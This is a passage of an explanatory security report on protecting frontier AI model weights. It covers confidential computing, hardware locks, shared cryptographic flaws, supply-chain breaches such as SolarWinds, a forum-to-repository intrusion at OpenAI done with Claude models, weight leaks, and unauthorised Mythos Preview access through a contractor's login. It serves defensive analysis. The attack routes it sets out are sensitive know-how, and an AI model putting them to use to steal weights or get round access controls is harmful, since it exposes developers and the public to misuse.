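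The maker's root key poses the widest risk because competing AI companies that may share nothing else depend on it. Customers can't replace it with their own. For one type of security chip in its equipment, NVIDIA says it does not support certificates from anyone else. A stolen factory key would do less damage because the maker could withdraw it, but customers' systems would then also reject genuine chips from that factory until the maker issued new certificates.

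The maker also needs accurate records of which certificate went to which chip. Without them, it might know that someone had extracted a chip's secret but not which certificate to withdraw. Customers also rely on the maker for up-to-date information. NVIDIA, for example, runs central services that supply approved measurements and report whether a certificate is still valid.

Compromising the key-release service usually affects only one developer, but it may be easier, because people have to be able to change the service's rules. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the design does not protect against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that anyone who can edit the rules can in effect decrypt the weights, even if the rules are correct.

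A developer can reduce these risks without removing them. NVIDIA's design separates the people who control key release from those who run the machines, so neither group has both powers by default. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a machine needs a key, and logging every use. To detect tampering with the protected program, they propose that several parties build it separately from the same source code and compare the results. If the files are identical, a thief could have altered them only by compromising every party's build system in the same way.

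When a developer replaces the protected program to fix a flaw, it also has to remove the old version from the approved list. Otherwise the key service will keep releasing the key to a program with a known weakness.

### Which AI chips support it

In July 2023, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU to support confidential computing. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, support covered three generations of its chips by December 2026: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Other makers were behind when elsiejang1 compared them in early 2026, though some may have added support since.

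| AI chips | Confidential computing on the chip itself | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Yes | December 2026 |
| AMD Instinct | No; it can extend the CPU's protection to the GPU | Early 2026 |
| Google TPU | No; it has other features, such as a secure start-up process | Early 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No; Amazon isolates the machines in other ways | Early 2026 |

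Rubin's main advance is scale, since it protects a rack's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as one area. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, as NVIDIA reports up to 98% of the performance of unprotected machines. NVIDIA now also offers a version in which an AI developer controls dedicated machines at another company's site without needing to trust that company.

Support for NVIDIA chips is not enough for a developer that also uses other kinds. Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips, and OpenAI has made deals for chips from AMD and Broadcom. A developer could keep its most sensitive weights on chips with confidential computing, but elsiejang1 expects this to become harder as companies use a wider mix of hardware. If one group of machines held the same weights without this protection, a thief could steal them from there.

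Confidential computing also covers only part of a model's life. The published designs are for running a finished model, and NVIDIA's 2026 design explicitly excludes training. If training takes place outside a protected area, a readable copy of the weights exists before anyone encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers either to destroy that copy after encrypting the model or to train in a protected area from the start.

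NVIDIA's 2026 design does not meet all of RAND's conditions for SL4 either. RAND requires protection against physical attacks, which NVIDIA says its design does not cover. RAND also wants the key to stay inside the protected area, but in NVIDIA's design an outside service sends it there. The design is still a large improvement over leaving readable weights in ordinary memory, particularly against a dishonest administrator or a thief who has broken into the operating system.

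### Locking a model to its hardware

A stolen copy of the weights normally runs on any suitable machine. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) proposes altering the model so that it works properly only on particular hardware. The aim is to make a stolen model inconvenient to use, whereas confidential computing is meant to prevent the theft.

Their "soft" locks make the model slow or inaccurate on other hardware. Chips differ in the shortcuts they can use to run a model faster, such as skipping weights that are zero or storing numbers with fewer digits. The researchers trained models to work with one shortcut and fail with another. An image classifier that was 93% accurate in the approved setting fell to 10% in another, which is no better than guessing among its ten categories. Retraining could undo some of the locks. In some cases, about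 five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. A thief could also imitate the approved hardware in software, though in a test with a small language model this roughly halved the speed.

The "hard" locks encrypt or scramble the weights, using a characteristic of the hardware as the key. One version counts how many clock cycles a GPU takes to add a series of numbers. Another uses the tiny rounding errors of a particular type of GPU. A third uses the pattern that appears in a chip's memory when it is switched on, which varies from chip to chip because of small manufacturing differences.

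Only the memory pattern can serve as a per-device key. The clock count is the same for whole families of chips, and in the researchers' tests two different NVIDIA products gave identical results. It can also take at most about a million values, far too few for a strong encryption key. A lock based on the clock count therefore has the same weakness as a secret that a manufacturer puts in every device, because anyone who owns one chip of the right type has the key.

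Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own, and they assume the thief has the model but not the approved hardware. That assumption may suit a company that wants to stop customers from copying a model off a specialised device, but it suits frontier models less well because many of them run on chips that are widely sold.

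## Flaws in shared chips, code and cryptography

Giving each device its own key limits the damage when a thief extracts one key, but it does much less against a flaw in how all the devices create or use their keys. Someone who finds such a flaw can attack any of the devices, which makes it a class break even though no two devices share a secret.

The shared part can be a piece of code, as in the weak keys that researchers reported in 2017. It can be a feature that competing chip-makers all chose, like the one that failed in the confidential-computing research of 2025. It can also be the mathematics, which governments and AI companies warned about in December 2026.

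### ROCA: different keys from one faulty library

Smart cards and security chips often create their own keys. For RSA encryption, a chip picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and puts their product in the public key. Anyone who could work out the primes from the product would have the private key, so the chip has to choose them from a range too large to search.

The German chip-maker Infineon supplied a code library that sped up key creation by picking only primes of a particular form, which left far fewer to choose from. Each chip still had a different key, but Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key alone, without touching the chip. The flaw is called ROCA, after the paper's title.

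The calculation could take up to about 100 years on one processor core for a key of the usual length, although an attacker could split the work among thousands of cores. ROCA was therefore a less complete break than the HDCP leak, after which anyone could calculate device keys with little effort.

The faulty library had been used since at least 2012 in identity cards, login tokens and laptop security chips. Some of these products had passed official security certification. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or even a thousand times higher.

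Estonians use their identity cards to log in to government services, sign contracts and vote online. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The researchers told the Estonian authorities at the end of August 2017, and the government told the public within a week.

Estonia left the vulnerable cards working for about two months while it prepared a repair, because blocking them immediately would have cut their holders off from online services. It closed the public database of the cards' public keys, which made the keys harder to collect. It then released an update that cardholders could install from home. The update switched the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, a different public-key method that their chips already supported. On 3 November Estonia suspended the certificates of cards that still had the old keys and gave their holders until the end of March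 2018 to update. There is no known case of an Estonian card being misused through ROCA.

An AI developer could face the same choice. Its key service can reject one compromised chip with little disruption, but if every chip has the same flaw, rejecting them all shuts down the model. Estonia avoided a long shutdown because its cards supported a second cryptographic method. Without one, it would have had to replace the cards.

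### Confidential computing and physical access

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on processors that offer confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three affected Intel processors, and two also affected AMD's.

These processors encrypt a protected program's data before writing it to main memory, so that the machine's operator can't read it there. The researchers obtained secrets from protected areas despite the encryption. In some experiments, the secrets included keys that sign attestations, so a remote customer could no longer rely on an attestation as evidence that a machine was protecting its data.

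All three attacks required someone with physical access to install a device on the machine. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA's design for AI companies has a similar exclusion.

The reply describes the products correctly, but it leaves out some of the people customers worry about. A developer that runs its model in its own guarded building loses little, because an attacker would first have to get past the guards. But if it installs the model on another organisation's premises, it has to worry about that organisation's staff, who can open the machines. Confidential computing still makes theft harder in that case, but the developer has to trust whoever controls the building.

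*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to a property shared by the memory encryption in current processors. Intel's and AMD's designs differ in many ways, but both have this property, so buying from both makers would not have avoided the problem.

A software update can't remove that property, because the encryption is part of the processor's circuits. An earlier version of Intel's technology for consumer computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix as of 2026, and proposes instead that an organisation vouch for its own machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) has the related aim of giving customers evidence that a protected program is running in a real data centre. Either approach would make it harder for a thief to pass off a machine in a private workshop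 as a trustworthy one, although customers would then depend on the organisation vouching for the machines.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US agencies also said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

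The NSA's guidance lists several methods that operators should find and remove. The NSA had not approved any of them for those networks, but the guidance does not state that anyone has broken or weakened them.

The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not name the algorithms. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

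On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to those standards. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

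According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. ROCA affected only chips that used one company's RSA library, whereas a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every correct implementation of it. Switching suppliers therefore doesn't help if the new supplier uses the same algorithm. Nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses affect any of the protections around model weights.

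Keeping the details secret gives defenders time, but nobody knows how much. Two companies reached their findings separately within months of each other, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

### Chrome and the P-256 keys

A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites. Browsers follow the signatures up to a root key they already trust, much as a customer checks a chip's certificate. Many authorities sign with elliptic-curve keys. P-256 is a standard curve for these keys, and P-384 is a larger one. Two authorities can have different keys on the same curve.

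On 3 December Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Visitors to sites that still depend on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google did not say why it had chosen P-256. Martin (2026) points out in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that the decision may reflect the NSA's guidance rather than knowledge of a specific weakness. The replacements Google recommends meet an older NSA standard that never allowed P-256.

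The change affects 23% of unexpired web certificates according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), and about 25% according to Chrome. Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, counted 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, which belong to eight companies. Authorities divide their work among many certificates so that a problem with one affects only the sites that depend on it. This limits the damage from the theft of a single key, but it would not limit the damage from a flaw in the P-256 curve, which all 340 share.

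| Company | Share of all unexpired web certificates that depend on its P-256 keys | Its issuing certificates on P-256 | Its issuing certificates on larger curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% | 9 | 0 |
| Sectigo | 5.8% | 248 | 30 |
| SSL.com | 2.0% | 4 | 48 |
| Five others together | Under 0.1% | 76 | 90 |

The number of keys is also a poor measure of how concentrated the risk is. Sectigo has 248 issuing certificates on P-256, but 65% of the affected web certificates, or about 15% of all web certificates, were issued under just one of Google's nine.

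Google's authority had sensible reasons to use P-256. P-256 made websites load slightly faster, and the larger P-384 seemed to add nothing against the threat everyone was planning for, because experts expected a quantum computer to break both curves at about the same time.

Most website owners will probably notice nothing, because nearly all the affected certificates expire before the deadline and authorities can sign the replacements with a different key. The authorities have more to do, especially Google's, which has the most certificates to move and no issuing certificates on larger curves. SSL.com already has 48. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, is unaffected because its elliptic-curve keys already use P-384.

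Chrome's rule doesn't cover private certificate authorities, which organisations run for their own networks. A company has to look for old algorithms there on its own initiative, because no browser deadline will force it to find them.

### Making algorithms replaceable

According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the NSA's advice treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than the algorithm's strength. Security specialists call this ability cryptographic agility, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* presents it as part of the move to post-quantum methods. A system bought today may still use the same cryptography many years from now. The NSA wants operators to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't update.

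The earlier cases show that flaws are easier to fix in software than in hardware. Estonia could change the algorithm on its cards with a software update. Owners of the processors in the 2025 research can't change how the chips encrypt memory, and owners of computers with a leaked Boot Guard key can't change the value fused into the hardware. The NSA warns that organisations that buy equipment without post-quantum protection may later have to pay for new hardware.

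Cryptographic agility, the ability to switch algorithms quickly, is more useful for signatures than for encryption. If someone finds a way to forge an algorithm's signatures, a company can block further forgeries by no longer accepting that algorithm's signatures. Replacing an encryption algorithm doesn't protect files that a thief has already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. A developer therefore has to replace a doubtful encryption algorithm before anyone copies the files it protects.

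A company that can change the cryptographic algorithm on all its machines at once also has to protect the update system, because a thief who took it over could switch the machines to a weak algorithm. After a change, the company has to remove the old algorithm, since machines that still accept it remain exposed to its flaws.

The replacements may also have flaws. Two of NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra patterns that make the calculations efficient. On 30 November, in research unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some structured-lattice problems. The attack would need a large quantum computer.

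The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by outside cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The best attacks already known are much faster against them. The new attack's importance is theoretical. It shows that the security of such schemes could grow much more slowly than people had believed if designers scaled them up in a certain way. The group expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards any easier to break.

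NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Otto reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. The review group still recommends moving to the standards, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

The move to post-quantum cryptography could still replace one shared dependence with another. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed a faster switch to NIST's standards. If most of the industry adopts the same two lattice methods, a practical attack on structured lattices would affect nearly everyone.

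The review group recommends hybrids as one remedy. A hybrid protects the same data with two algorithms based on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both. Google recommends a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older elliptic-curve method for web traffic. The group also wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, "even at some cost in efficiency".

Newer algorithms have also had fewer years of scrutiny, and some will fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, and the best time to find such a flaw is before deployment. A company that had adopted HAWK early for variety would have been worse off than one that kept an older method.

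### When variety makes a theft easier

A serious objection to using varied designs to protect model weights is that a flaw in any one design is enough to expose the weights, as the worked example with ten storage places showed.

The answer depends on whether a thief has to defeat one of the designs or all of them. Suppose a thief can obtain encrypted copies of the weights, and each of two encryption algorithms has an independent 1% chance (again an invented figure) of failing over some period.

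| How the developer uses the two algorithms | Chance that the weights are exposed |
|---|---|
| The first algorithm on every copy | 1% |
| The first on half of the copies, the second on the rest | 1.99% |
| Both on every copy, as a hybrid | 0.01% |

Encrypting some copies with one algorithm and the rest with the other nearly doubles the risk, while encrypting every copy with both cuts it to a hundredth. The same holds for chips and suppliers. If a developer moves half of its machines to a second maker's chips, it exposes the same weights to the flaws of both makers. Putting a second maker's product in front of the first gives better protection than either alone, because a thief has to get through both.

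The figure of 0.01% also assumes that the two algorithms fail independently. If the same library creates the keys for both, one mistake in that library could defeat the hybrid. A second layer also adds code, and a bug in that code could let an attacker bypass both layers.

Developers can't always keep every copy of their model weights on one kind of chip. Several buy more than one kind, and one supplier may not be able to provide enough. These developers can limit the damage from a flaw in one maker's chips by keeping each model on one kind of chip where possible, so that the flaw exposes only some of their models.

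Variety between companies doesn't have this drawback, but a single company has little reason to pay for it, as the worked example showed. Public bodies can help by widening the choice. For example, if NIST approves several good algorithms, a company can choose an unusual one without relying only on its own judgment of the mathematics.

### Many safeguards on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design in which variety only helps the defender. The design is meant to stop people from using AI chips without permission, for example after a theft. It shows how a designer can spread one security function over many parts, though it doesn't protect the secrecy of weights.

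Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as some of its addition or the routing of data. A block allows that work only while it has an up-to-date licence:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block creates a new random number and sends it to the authority that grants permission.
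3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops work when none is left.

An attacker usually needs only one weakness, but in Petrie's design they would have to get past most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

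Ten thousand copies of the same block would make physical tampering much harder, but they would all have the same design flaws. Petrie therefore suggests several independently designed types of block with different algorithms, including some that use no cryptography. The type without cryptography is fairly weak, since after five years of use it might withstand only about a year of guessing, but adding it to the chip doesn't make the other types easier to defeat.

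The design also allows little change to its cryptography after manufacture. Petrie would build the authority's public key into the circuit to prevent tampering or mistakes, so nobody could replace it in a finished chip. The mixture of algorithms has to be right when the factory makes the chip.

All the blocks would also depend on the keys that sign licences. Anyone who stole a signing key could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

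The off-switch is still a proposal. Chip-makers would have to agree to include it, new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and older chips without the blocks would stay in use for years after that. A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. The licence requests would send about 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip, which might worry operators of data centres that are cut off from outside networks to prevent leaks.

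Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular model weights. Chips with such a control could block a stolen model from running, but the thief could still run it on chips without the control.

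## Shared logins, suppliers and partners

A company can have sound chips and cryptography and still lose secrets through another organisation that it trusts. AI developers run software written by other companies, use one login for many services, and give contractors access to their systems. Someone who breaks into a trusted supplier or partner may gain whatever access the developer gave that organisation. Some partners already have a copy of the model, so an attacker could steal it from them without entering the developer's network.

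### SolarWinds: an update that customers trusted

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their computer networks. On 13 December 2020 it acknowledged that hackers had put malicious code into Orion's updates. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The hackers altered the software before SolarWinds signed it, so the company unknowingly signed their code, and customers who checked the signature found it genuine. Unlike Storm-0558, which needed a stolen key to forge logins, these hackers didn't have to steal SolarWinds's signing key.

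About 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers used Orion. In a filing on 14 December that Krebs on Security (2020) reported, the company said that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed the altered version. The hackers ignored most of those customers, although people often quote 18,000 as the number of victims. In a later filing, covered in The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, SolarWinds estimated that the hackers had used the update to hack fewer than 100. If both figures are close to their limits, that is about one in 180.

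The US government's count was slightly higher, at roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek. Early reports had put the number of victims above 250. SolarWinds considers its estimate consistent with the government's, and the two could differ because the hackers also used other routes. Brandon Wales, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told the Wall Street Journal in January 2021 that about 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

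Some of the breaches led to others. The hackers entered Mimecast, an email-security company, through Orion and stole a certificate that connected its service to customers' Microsoft accounts. About 10% of Mimecast's customers used that type of connection, and the hackers targeted only a handful of them, but a customer could have been exposed this way without ever installing Orion. Microsoft, which had also installed the altered update, found that the hackers had viewed some of its source code.

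The altered updates went out between March and June 2020. Nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye traced a theft of its tools to Orion. Microsoft then took control of an internet address that the hackers used to direct infected machines. SolarWinds released clean software and later began building each version in several separate environments and comparing the results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend much the same precaution for the program that decrypts model weights.

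The 18,000 figure is the more worrying one for an AI developer. The hackers pursued only a hundred or so customers because they had little interest in the rest, and they would probably have pursued a company with valuable weights.

### Hacktron: from a help forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron reached one of OpenAI's private code repositories through the company's public help forum. They did it as research and published their account in mid-September.

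OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a discussion platform from another company. Bradbury (2026) explains in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the researchers first used a flaw in the forum software to take over the forum's server. A second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets people use one account for several services, gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. Some worked for OpenAI, and one employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was connected to the company's private code.

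Hacktron said it took "less than 72 hours" to get from the first discovery to the repository, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 found the forum flaw but couldn't produce a reliable attack from it. The newer Opus 5 produced one overnight.

To prove they had got in, the researchers used the employee's account to propose a harmless change to the code. They then stopped without examining the source code, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500. The payment was for the sign-on flaw only, because OpenAI's reward programme did not cover the forum software. The forum flaw also affected dozens of other large online services,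 so a repair at OpenAI alone was not enough.

None of these accounts says that the researchers reached model weights. Companies don't normally keep weights in a code repository because the files are far too large, so breaking into the repository doesn't automatically give access to the weights. The code could still have been useful to a thief, because it may describe the architecture needed to run stolen weights. The researchers showed that they could propose a change, but they did not test whether OpenAI's staff would have accepted a malicious one.

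The weakness was in how the systems were connected. OpenAI employees used the same login for the company's source code and for a help forum, which held little that needed to be secret and which the company had no obvious reason to guard as closely. The flaw in the sign-on system therefore made the forum as sensitive as the most powerful account that had visited it. Hacktron said the accounts could also have been connected to other services, such as Slack and Outlook.

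Three people worked for three days, a total of nine days of work, which is less than the several weeks that RAND allows a single professional hacker in its second-lowest attacker class, OC2. They were skilled specialists, and a code repository is not a weight store, so the comparison is weak evidence of OpenAI's security level. But it suggests that the time limits in RAND's 2024 table are out of date now that AI models can do part of the work.

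### LLaMA and Mistral: copies that partners held

Two known leaks of model weights began with copies the developer had given out on purpose. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion weights. It sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them.

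Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't remove the copies people were already passing directly to one another. It kept approving researchers, and told reporters it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to ask how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July the company released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

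Meta could check whether an applicant was a real researcher, but it couldn't control what happened to the files afterwards. Every approved person became a single point of failure for the whole release, and each additional approval made a leak more likely.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak, though it had shared its model with far fewer recipients. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and people soon noticed that it behaved like one of Mistral's. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an old model that Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2.

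Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its model or trace the source of a copy. A watermark may deter an employee who expects to be caught, but it doesn't undo a leak. Mistral didn't demand that the user remove the model, and Mensch suggested on the model's page that the user might credit the company. He could be relaxed about the leak because Mistral already had better models. A developer whose best model had leaked would be in a much worse position.

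As far as anyone has established, the leaked files in both cases came from copies that the developer had chosen to share. The result for the developer is the same as after a theft, but the way the files got out may explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights even though these leaks are well known.

### Mythos Preview: access through a contractor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Selected organisations could use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), describes the programme as a way to manage misuse by keeping the model in secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls.

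A small group in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's source, the group had used the model regularly since that first day, though not for cybersecurity. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

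Information from a second supplier also helped the group. Fortune (2026) reports that other hackers had taken information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, and that the group used it to help work out where to find the model. This information alone would not have let anyone in, but the contractor's login might not have been enough without it. Anthropic had given the two companies different things for different purposes, and neither would necessarily have known what the other held.

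Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the access went beyond that vendor. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the company had detected the group through its own monitoring before the report arrived.

According to published accounts, the group used the model on machines it didn't control and never had the weights. Some commentary makes the incident sound more like a theft than it was. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, for example, calls it a reported breach of Anthropic's systems and perhaps the most significant of several recent incidents at the company.

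### Why using a model is different from having its weights

Users of a hosted model send it requests and receive answers, while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines. Someone with a stolen login can therefore do what its owner can, but only while the login works.

| | A stolen login to the model | A stolen copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the access | The developer closes the account | Nobody can |
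| Seeing what the thief does | The developer may have records of the requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Safeguards outside the model, such as filters | Still in place, unless the account is exempt | Gone |
| Safeguards trained into the model | Still in place | The thief can remove them |
| Passing it on | Others lose access when the account closes | Every recipient can keep a copy and make more |

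Unauthorised use can still do serious harm. Someone with access to Mythos Preview could have looked for flaws in other people's software, and closing the account afterwards would not have undone any attack that used them. A user can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it. That usually takes many requests, which the developer may notice, and the imitation may be less capable than the original.

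The distinction is less clear when a model runs on a customer's premises, which RAND treats as a separate environment. The customer may have the right only to use the model, but the weights are in a building that the customer controls. Whether the customer's staff could copy them depends on protections such as confidential computing, which the 2025 attacks showed to be limited against people with physical access to the hardware.

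Evaluators and security researchers may also have more powerful logins than ordinary customers, because they need to see what a model can do without its usual filters. If one of these logins is stolen, closing it is no harder than closing a customer's, but the thief can do more with it before it is closed.

### Suppliers that several developers share

The SolarWinds breach was dangerous because thousands of organisations used the same supplier. The few leading frontier AI developers also buy from many of the same companies. The table covers only contracts and customer relationships that were public by the end of 2025.

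| Type of supplier | Known overlap | How close the supplier is to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Google and Microsoft each serve both Anthropic and OpenAI; CoreWeave serves Meta and OpenAI | Run machines on which developers may store and use weights |
| Chip designers | NVIDIA supplies Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, among others | Design the chips and write the low-level software that handle weights |
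| Chip manufacturers | TSMC makes chips for NVIDIA and AMD, and also makes Google's and Amazon's AI chips | Make the chips before any weights are on them |
| Data suppliers | Mercor has worked for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | Don't normally need weights, but may know about a developer's plans and methods |

OpenAI and Anthropic share more cloud providers than they used to. OpenAI once depended almost entirely on Microsoft, and Anthropic was known mainly as a customer of Amazon and Google, but both needed more computing power than those suppliers could provide. In November 2025 OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. These deals make each company less vulnerable to one provider's prices or outages. They may also put copies of the same model in more clouds, and mean that a serious break-in at any of the three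 largest providers could affect both companies.

Cloud providers separate their customers, so a thief who steals Anthropic's login doesn't get into OpenAI's account, even if both use the same provider. The danger to several customers at once comes from the systems and keys that the provider uses to run its whole service, such as the Microsoft signing key that Storm-0558 stole. A developer that runs its own key service depends less on them.

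NVIDIA sells to cloud providers as well as to AI developers, so a developer that moves from Amazon to Microsoft to avoid a shared weakness may find the same NVIDIA chips and software there. Google depends less on NVIDIA because it designs its own AI chips, but TSMC manufactures both companies' chips. TSMC is probably a greater risk to the supply of chips than to the secrecy of weights, because a halt in production would not affect existing models.

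Some shared software comes without a contract. Many developers train and run models with PyTorch, a free library that began at Meta, and a program that does this has to read the weights. In December 2022 PyTorch's maintainers found that a malicious package had replaced one of the components in their experimental daily version. People who installed that version on Linux between 25 and 30 December could have received the package. The stable version was not affected, and the maintainers removed the component and told users to uninstall it. There is no public evidence that anyone lost model weights. The case resembles SolarWinds on a much smaller scale. A developer has a better chance of avoiding such a package if it waits before installing new versions and tests them on machines without weights.

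Breaches of data suppliers are easy to underrate because these companies are further from the weights. They recruit people to write questions, grade answers and set tasks for models in training. The suppliers may learn from this work what a developer's next model is for, what it does badly and how the developer's systems are organised. The Mythos Preview group used that sort of knowledge. Developers already worry about rivals learning it. After Meta bought 49% of the data supplier Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google planned to do the same.

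What matters more than the number of suppliers is how much access each one has. Suppose that a developer has 20 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach over some period, and that any breach would lead all the way to the weights. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier examples. The chance that the developer loses its weights through a supplier is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18.2%.

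If separate barriers inside the developer's network would stop 95% of the thieves who arrive through a supplier, each supplier contributes a risk of 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. For all 20, the total is

1 − 0.9995^20 ≈ 1.0%.

Without the barriers, the developer would need to drop 19 of its 20 suppliers to get the same result, which few companies could do. But if even one supplier had direct access, the risk would go back up to about 2%, however well the barriers worked against the other 19.

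### Safer access for outside evaluators

A developer can often do without a particular supplier, but it is harder to do without outside evaluators. They test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and their findings are more credible because they don't work for the developer. Evaluators need enough access to the model for their tests to be reliable, but the more access they have, the more a thief could gain by breaking into the evaluator, which may be a small organisation with a small security budget.

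*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) discussed a compromise in which researchers get the minimum access their work requires while the developer keeps the model from spreading. Earlier that year, Meta had given every approved researcher LLaMA's full weights, whatever the research was about. Many tests require only a model's answers. Some require access to its internal calculations, but the evaluator could still run those tests on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

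*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the report of a taskforce set up by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute. It appeared in May, a month after the Mythos Preview incident. Its central finding, as summarised in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, is that the way evaluators get access is itself a security problem. The terms of access vary widely between countries, companies and individual agreements, and there is no agreed vocabulary for them.

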